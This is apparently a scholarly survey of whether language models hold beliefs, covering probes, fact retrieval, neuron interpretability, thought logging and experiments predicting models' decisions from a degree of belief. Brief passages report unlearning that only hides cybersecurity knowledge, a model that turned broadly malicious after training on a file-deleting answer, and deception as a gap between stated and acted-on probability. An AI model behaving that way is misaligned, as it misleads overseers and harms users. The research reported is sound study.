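The Othello probes did well on use, because changing the model's internal board state changed its moves. The truth probes failed on coherence. None of these sensible conditions requires beliefs to be separate. A model could have a single truth signal that it applies to whatever sentence it is processing. That signal could meet all four conditions even if the model stored its information as inseparably as Ramsey and colleagues thought Network A did. Someone who thinks folk psychology requires little of beliefs could then say that the model has beliefs, while a defender of the 1990 argument could still deny it.

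All these methods also need controls. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that probes, and even some methods that intervene on a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

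### Forgetting, retrieving and inferring

Someone who has forgotten where his keys are differs from someone who still has the information but can't retrieve it, and recent work suggests that this distinction matters for language models. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by training it further. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained this way to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model's failure to produce a fact is therefore poor evidence that the training removed it.

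Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning from retrieval more directly. A model that has learned a country's capital from the sentence "The capital of X is Y" may give the right answer after "The capital of X is" but not after "The capital of X:". Jang and colleagues trained one model on facts in five such forms and another on the same facts only as statements. They then taught both models new facts, all as statements. Both models could complete the statements almost equally well, but their answers differed sharply when the prompts took other forms. Jang and colleagues could also enable or block the retrieval of a fact that a model had already learned by changing the model's activity just before the answer. The same change worked for other facts, and even for other kinds, such as currencies instead of capitals.

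These models seem to retrieve facts through a mechanism that is partly independent of the facts themselves. The facts could still be stored separately and share that mechanism, but separate storage becomes harder to test, because a change to the mechanism can look like the loss of a fact. This kind of retrieval also makes the stored facts less like beliefs in the ordinary sense. If a woman could tell us the capital of France only when we began the sentence for her, we would hesitate to say that she simply believed it was Paris.

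Testing Clouseau's case requires evidence about inference. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied two-step questions that go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. To get from Chicago to Springfield, a model has to use the fact that Chicago is in Illinois. The researchers found small sets of neurons that carried out single steps, such as the one from city to state, and could change the model's answer by changing the activity of those neurons. An intermediate representation with fairly clear content therefore affects the conclusion, which is much closer to Clouseau's reasoning than anything in Network A.

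This is not quite the same as his case, because he had two beliefs that would each have been enough, so switching one off might only activate the other. In a language model, researchers could avoid this problem by choosing a question the model can answer by two routes and recording which route is active before switching anything off. If only one were active, there would be a fact about which stored item the model had relied on. If both were partly active, the answer would be a matter of degree, as Corbí suggested.

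### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers proposes a much more ambitious test: building a "thought logging" system that takes a full description of an AI system's computations and relevant facts about its surroundings, and lists its propositional attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. He expects building such a system to take decades.

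The log would require a theory of content, which explains what makes a state about queens or about Paris. Most such theories appeal to information, use or both. On an information-based theory, a pattern represents cats if it normally occurs when there are cats in the input. On a use-based theory, it represents cats if strengthening it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. Chalmers notes that information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open. Probes rely mainly on information, and ROME relies almost entirely on use.

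The log would also have to record propositions nobody thought to look for, whereas researchers have to train most probes for one proposition at a time. It would have to record the attitude as well as the content, since a state about an earthquake could be a belief that one has happened or a goal of causing one. Existing methods mostly detect states that resemble beliefs.

Chalmers says that his project does not require a language of thought, and that networks can have propositional attitudes even if they are not built around them. This is plausible if the project only lists attitudes, but he also hopes for "reason logging", which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in producing it. A reason log for Clouseau would have to record whether he relied on his belief about the train or his belief about the hotel. With reason logging, then, the project needs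 something like the separate causes that Ramsey and colleagues said networks could not have, though these causes might be spread over many units.

He answers eliminativists by allowing that belief and desire may be crude categories. Researchers could replace them with "generalized" attitudes, which need not involve a mind. By this standard, even a thermostat has a goal and represents the temperature. This is a reasonable way to study machines without first deciding whether they have minds, but the standard is so easy to meet that the existence of generalized attitudes doesn't count against eliminativism. Paul Churchland never denied that brains represent things, and his points in activation space would qualify as generalized attitudes.

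Some AI systems store information as separate items because engineers built them that way. A language agent combines a language model with a memory of notes in ordinary language, and an engineer can delete one note without touching the rest. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds it "hard to resist the conclusion" that language agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense. The notes affect what the agent does, but the model's weights also contain information, which may conflict with the notes. If a note gives one closing time for a bank and the weights favour another, it may be unclear which is the agent's belief. Stich's 1983 worry about separate stores for talking and acting would then apply to the agent.

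### Neurons that mostly serve one concept

Researchers long thought that single neurons in a network were hard to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. Chalmers describes one that Anthropic, Claude's developer, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. One of its units responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening the corresponding activity in Claude made the model talk about the bridge constantly.

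In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that this second network is often unnecessary. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two directions separately. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these directions have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He warns that the figure depends on how much weak activity one includes and what one counts as a single job. The neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages.

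A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supports a similar conclusion for another model. Most neurons had a single or dominant function, though some mixed unrelated ones. Short descriptions of the neurons were enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, when the comparison was with random text. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, an explanation of one step in a large model may have to include many neurons.

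Ramsey and colleagues limited their 1990 argument to networks whose hidden units do not stand for anything as easy to name as fur or dogs. If most neurons in language models do stand for such things, the argument does not apply to these models, whatever it shows about Network A. That would remove a reason to deny that the models have separate beliefs, but it would not show that they have them.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John", both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. The neuron has one clear effect, but it helps to produce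 two unrelated facts, and removing it could disturb both. It would therefore be odd to call it the belief that John wrote a Gospel.

A belief depends on how its concepts are combined. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" involve the same three concepts, so a list of active concepts doesn't distinguish them. It also doesn't distinguish a belief from a wish or a supposition with the same content. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that partly solves the problem of combination. They trained one probe to find names in a model's activity and another to find countries, and used a third to match the names with the countries. Together, the probes could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. But the model had just read about Greg, so the probes were again detecting momentary activity, not lasting storage.

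For lasting facts, Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, and the model could recall the fact by several paths. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. This puts language models between the semantic networks of the 1970s, which had one node for each proposition, and Network A, in which Ramsey and colleagues thought individual propositions were unreadable. A fact may be like a route through a city. Routes share streets, so closing one street affects many of them, but there is still a definite answer to which route a driver took. If the comparison is right, a model could meet folk psychology's requirement that beliefs be separate causes while failing its apparent requirement that one belief can disappear alone.

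### From language models to people

If further experiments showed that language models store separable facts, that would refute the general claim that a network with distributed storage can't have them. It would also show that learning can produce them without an engineer building in a language of thought. But neither this result nor the opposite one would show whether people store beliefs as separate states, because language models may be poor models of human memory.

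The complaint that Network A could not learn a fact from a single telling applies to a language model's weights too, since developers train them on enormous amounts of text. Language models' humanlike answers are weak evidence that they store information as people do. Developers train them to reproduce what people write, so we should expect similar answers however differently the two store information. Similar patterns of activity would be better evidence, but Dujmović and Bowers's warning that different mechanisms can produce matching patterns applies here too.

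The experiments that would settle the matter for people also can't be done. Neuroscientists can't record every neuron in Clouseau's brain while he thinks about the butler, or erase the hotel from his memory and have him think it through again from exactly the same starting point. The work on language models can provide a clearer idea of what to look for, since it has shown that facts can be distributed, readable and causally active at the same time. A follower of Dennett would say that none of this decides whether the models themselves have beliefs, and would prefer the approach of *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which tests whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its answers.

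## Whether attributing beliefs to language models predicts what they do, 2024 to 2026

Interpretationists can judge from a language model's behavior whether it has beliefs, without looking inside it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman wrote in 2025 that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. The economist Smolin and the computer scientist Wilder quoted them and based an experiment on part of this idea.

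Attributing beliefs to a system requires assuming that it is rational because, as Wilder points out in *do llms have beliefs*, any behaviour fits some sufficiently strange set of beliefs and preferences. A model that recommended medical tests only for healthy patients might believe that the sick ones were well, or might want their illnesses to go unnoticed. Predictability isn't enough to justify attributing beliefs, since a clock is predictable and people don't explain the time it shows by attributing beliefs to it.

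### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In the game of Werewolf, players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model saw what one innocent player knew partway through a game, and judged whether another player was a werewolf.
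- In the scientific cases, the model read about two versions of a survey experiment and judged which would produce the higher average response.

They asked 16 questions about every case. Three were about probability and asked for a number, a choice between five ranges, or a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve gave the model a rule for deciding, in three framings with four versions each. These are the three framings of one rule:

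- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

All three call for the same decision. If the probability of disease is p, the bet wins 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%. In the other versions, the thresholds are 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

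Suppose a model accepts this bet but declines the one with a threshold of 33.3%. It acts as if the probability were between the two thresholds. We can then predict that it will screen the patient if the stated threshold is 20% but not if it is 33.3%, and that it will give a probability of around 0.25 if asked.

Smolin and Wilder made this reasoning precise. They assumed that each model has one hidden number z for each case, between 0 and 1, which they read as its degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they linked z to the model's choice with the formula

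logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constants α and β belong to the question, and Smolin and Wilder estimated them from other cases. They required β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" when logit(z) = −α/β.

For example, suppose α is 2.77 and β is 2 (both invented values) for the question with the 20% threshold. Then −α/β is about −1.39, which is the logit of 0.2, so the model switches at the threshold it was given. If its other answers about a patient suggest that z is 1/3, then logit(z) is −0.69, the right-hand side is 2.77 − 1.38 = 1.39, and the predicted chance that the model will screen the patient is 80%. If they suggest that z is 1/9, the predicted chance is 20%.

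### Strong models and weak ones

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from a model's three answers about probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order, with 0.5 expected by chance. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing a more flexible link between z and the choices, made no detectable difference.

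The weaker models were also more sensitive to framing, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study, switched decisions close to the stated threshold in all three framings. For the best models, asking once for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

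The most impressive results came when Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from two of the three framings, two of the three domains, or both, and then predicted choices in the framing or domain they had left out. Predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models but became much less accurate for weaker ones. For example, constants estimated from decisions about kidney patients and Werewolf games helped predict a strong model's decisions about survey experiments, although Smolin and Wilder still had to infer z for each new case from the model's other answers about it.

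They also found that a model's degree of belief changes as it reasons. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason in writing about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. They add that models may reach their answers quite differently from people, and that the study covers only one-off decisions about a single unknown. In support of the sceptic, a spreadsheet that calculates a patient's risk and compares it with whatever threshold the user types in would pass the kidney test perfectly, because one number determines all its answers. Few people would say that the spreadsheet believes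 the patient is ill. An interpretationist can reply that the spreadsheet does only one thing, whereas a single language model handles patients, liars and survey experiments, and follows instructions in ordinary words. That difference is real, but it makes having beliefs depend on breadth as well as accuracy, and interpretationists would have to say how much breadth is enough.

The study also provides little evidence about lasting beliefs. The models were told to give their reasoning before each answer, so a strong model may have worked out a similar probability from scratch sixteen times. Its answers would then be coherent even if it had no view about the patient until someone asked.

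### Sceptics, and replies to them

*A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica Hullman, 2026) describes a speaker who mentioned the "reported beliefs" of language models. A listener interrupted to ask, "Why must you use the word beliefs?" The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent.

Other sceptics have been blunter. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge called a language model "just a statistical algorithm" and said "it does not think or consider". The psychologist Gary Marcus called language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Emily Bender and her colleagues wrote in 2021 that the text they produce is not grounded in "communicative intent" or "any model of the world".

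*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines the two main ways of arguing against attributing beliefs to language models. Some sceptics appeal to how a model works or how it was trained. They say that if a model only predicts the next token, beliefs aren't needed to explain what it does. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the two explanations compete only if they can't both be true. Most people think that a man's neurons and his belief that there is a drink in the fridge both explain why he walked to it. "It predicts the next token" is also true whatever the model writes, so it doesn't help predict whether the model will, for example, recommend screening.

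Bender makes a different argument, that language models have the wrong history to understand anything. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this argument with Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and did not intend to depict him. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what speakers intend while learning to predict their words, and that nobody has established which kind of history understanding requires.

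Sceptics also point to mistakes. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with people who, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. Nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. Isolated mistakes therefore prove little, but widespread ones would matter, and the weak models in Smolin and Wilder's study gave answers that did not fit together well.

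Grzankowski and colleagues defend only a modest conclusion, based on undemanding accounts of belief such as Fodor's, on which a belief is an inner state with content and the right causal powers. They call such a state an "F-belief" and think it would be a real mental state even if human belief turned out to involve more. They are much more cautious about consciousness. Their position also needs different evidence from Smolin and Wilder's, because predicting a model's answers doesn't show that an inner state with the right content causes them. Probes and edits of the model's internal states are more relevant.

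Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question in a similar way in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They argue that language models have robust internal representations but leave open whether they have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, recommend starting from behaviour. They think it is a mistake to start by matching internal states to categories such as belief, because the methods are too fragile.

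Interpretationists can attribute beliefs to a language model without evidence about its inner workings. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the view that language models only pass on meaning from human texts, as photocopiers do, but then raise the problem that a model can apparently refer to something by a name it has invented. This is easier to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions of its own, and interpretationists can say that it does without claiming that it is conscious.

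### "The Whole Hog"

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*. They argue that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires, plans and intentions, though they decline to discuss consciousness. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, such as what the capital of France is. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and therefore believes them. They also argue that answering is an action, and that actions require intentions and goals.

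Cappelen and Dever say that sceptics who call a model "just" autocomplete commit a fallacy. A van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is just pigment. They add that we find out what other people think without examining their neurons or first settling on a theory of mind, and they see no reason to treat language models differently.

They are right about the fallacy, but their own argument depends heavily on the word "answers". They infer belief from speech, as the "cognitive suicide" argument against eliminativism did. A sceptic can reply, as the eliminativists did, that this assumes the point at issue. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) offers one way to make that reply. It argues that users give the outputs an "ersatz" meaning and can learn from them even though the model has asserted nothing. On that view, ChatGPT produced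 the word "Paris" without telling anyone anything, so there is no answer from which to infer a belief.

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* that safety training changes what language models say about their own minds, so asking the models themselves doesn't help much.

Murray Shanahan and his colleagues suggested a compromise in 2023: treat a chatbot as playing a role. Users can then predict what it will do from the character's beliefs, as they do with characters in a novel, without supposing that anyone has those beliefs. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, objects that we can predict a character in a play because the author and the actor have minds and know how such a person would behave. If nothing in the model has a mind, the predictions must succeed for some other reason, perhaps because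 the model learned from text by people who did have beliefs. Shevlin finds this explanation convincing for early models, whose voices and personalities kept changing, but less so for current assistants, which keep a stable character while they search the web and analyse new images.

### The model, the conversation or the character

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) considers what would have the beliefs, if there are any. The model itself, meaning the network's weights and design, is one candidate, but it may say incompatible things to the huge numbers of people who use it, and its weights do not change when a user tells it something. Goldstein and Lederman also conclude that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts a model's behaviour well enough. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may process one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and a single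 chip may handle many conversations at once.

Beckmann and Butlin think the model as it runs in one conversation is a better candidate. Chalmers prefers a "thread", which continues even if the company switches models partway through the conversation. Jonathan Birch rejects both. He argues that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of processing to the next, so the lasting partner that users seem to be talking to is an illusion.

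Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries forward much more from one token to the next than the transcript. When researchers asked Claude to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received the words without the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a switch probably replaces one mind with another.

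But a conversation may contain more than one character. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. The model then became malicious in general, and named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. Other researchers found a direction in the activity of such models that corresponds to this "evil" character, and could strengthen or suppress the character by changing the activity along that direction. Even a signal that seems to mark statements as true or false can depend on which character is active. Beckmann and Butlin therefore propose two further candidates: a character within one conversation, and a character that the same model adopts across many conversations.

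In Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated reasoning, answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, which suggests that some of the degree of belief comes from the model. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted each other better, so some of it also comes from the particular conversation. Researchers may not need to assign every belief to the same holder. A model is likely to name Paris as the capital of France in nearly every conversation, but its suspicion that a certain player is a werewolf exists only in the conversation about that game.

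### Churchland's question about good predictions

Paul Churchland's 1981 argument was about people, but it suggests an objection to the evidence from prediction. The hidden number z might be a useful fiction, like the circles in Ptolemy's astronomy. Smolin and Wilder infer z from a model's answers, so z could summarize the answers without causing them, just as the alchemist's redefined "mercury" only named shining and melting.

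The transfer between domains makes this less likely. Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions in domains they had not used to estimate the constants, whereas Ptolemy's followers adjusted their circles to fit the planets they were predicting. A strong model probably has some state that functions as an estimate of probability, but that state could still lack many of the properties that folk psychology attributes to beliefs, such as lasting from one day to the next.

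The malicious file-deleter is better evidence for Churchland. Folk psychology wouldn't lead us to expect someone who learned one destructive answer to a coding question to start admiring Hitler. Wilder notes that the traits models acquire together often go together in people, but that models switch between sets of traits in ways people don't. The best explanation so far refers to a direction in activation space, which is closer to the Churchlands' theory than to Fodor's. But the researchers still describe what lies in that direction as "evil", so they have added to the everyday vocabulary rather than replacing it.

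A follower of Churchland could propose a direct test: predict a model's answers from its internal activity, without mentioning beliefs, and compare the results with predictions from z. If the predictions from internal activity were much better, and researchers found nothing inside the model that corresponded to z, then z would look like one of Ptolemy's circles. If they found a state that matched z, and changing it changed all sixteen answers in the expected way, z would look more like temperature, which physicists kept after they learned about molecules.

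### Stich's doubt about "really believes"

Stich's work suggests a different conclusion, though this too is an inference from what he wrote about people. In 1983 he held that the standard for attributing a belief shifts from one conversation to the next. Suppose a model advising a player in a game of Werewolf says that Jamie is a werewolf. If the player wants to know how the model will vote, it seems true that the model believes this. It may seem false, even though the model's state is the same, if a philosopher asks whether the model has a lasting view about Jamie that it would keep while playing a different character.

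His 1991 argument adds that there may be no further fact about whether the model *really* believes it. He applied that argument only to seriously mistaken theories, but language models raise the difficulty even if folk psychology is right about people. In people, the state that guides a decision usually also lasts and belongs to a single person with a fairly stable character, so everyday users of the word "belief" have seldom had to decide which of these features matter most. A language model often has some of these features without the others.

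Interpretationists would say that their theory answers the question. Grzankowski and colleagues would look for an F-belief and might get a different answer. Both concepts are clear enough to use, but neither side can show that its concept is the everyday one just by pointing to how well it fits language models. In some cases, all of these views agree. If a model's answers about a patient had no connection with one another, for example, it would have no belief about whether the patient was ill.

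Even when there is no definite answer to whether a language model believes something, we can find out whether it will accept a bet, whether the same probability predicts its other decisions, and whether changing its internal activity changes them. Suppose a model's answer to a user puts a patient's risk at 5%, but it makes every other decision about that patient as if the risk were 40%. An evaluator can measure the mismatch and look for its cause without deciding whether the model believes the higher figure. Smolin and Wilder point out that researchers define deception as knowingly misleading someone, so calling the mismatch deception seems to require settling what the model believes.
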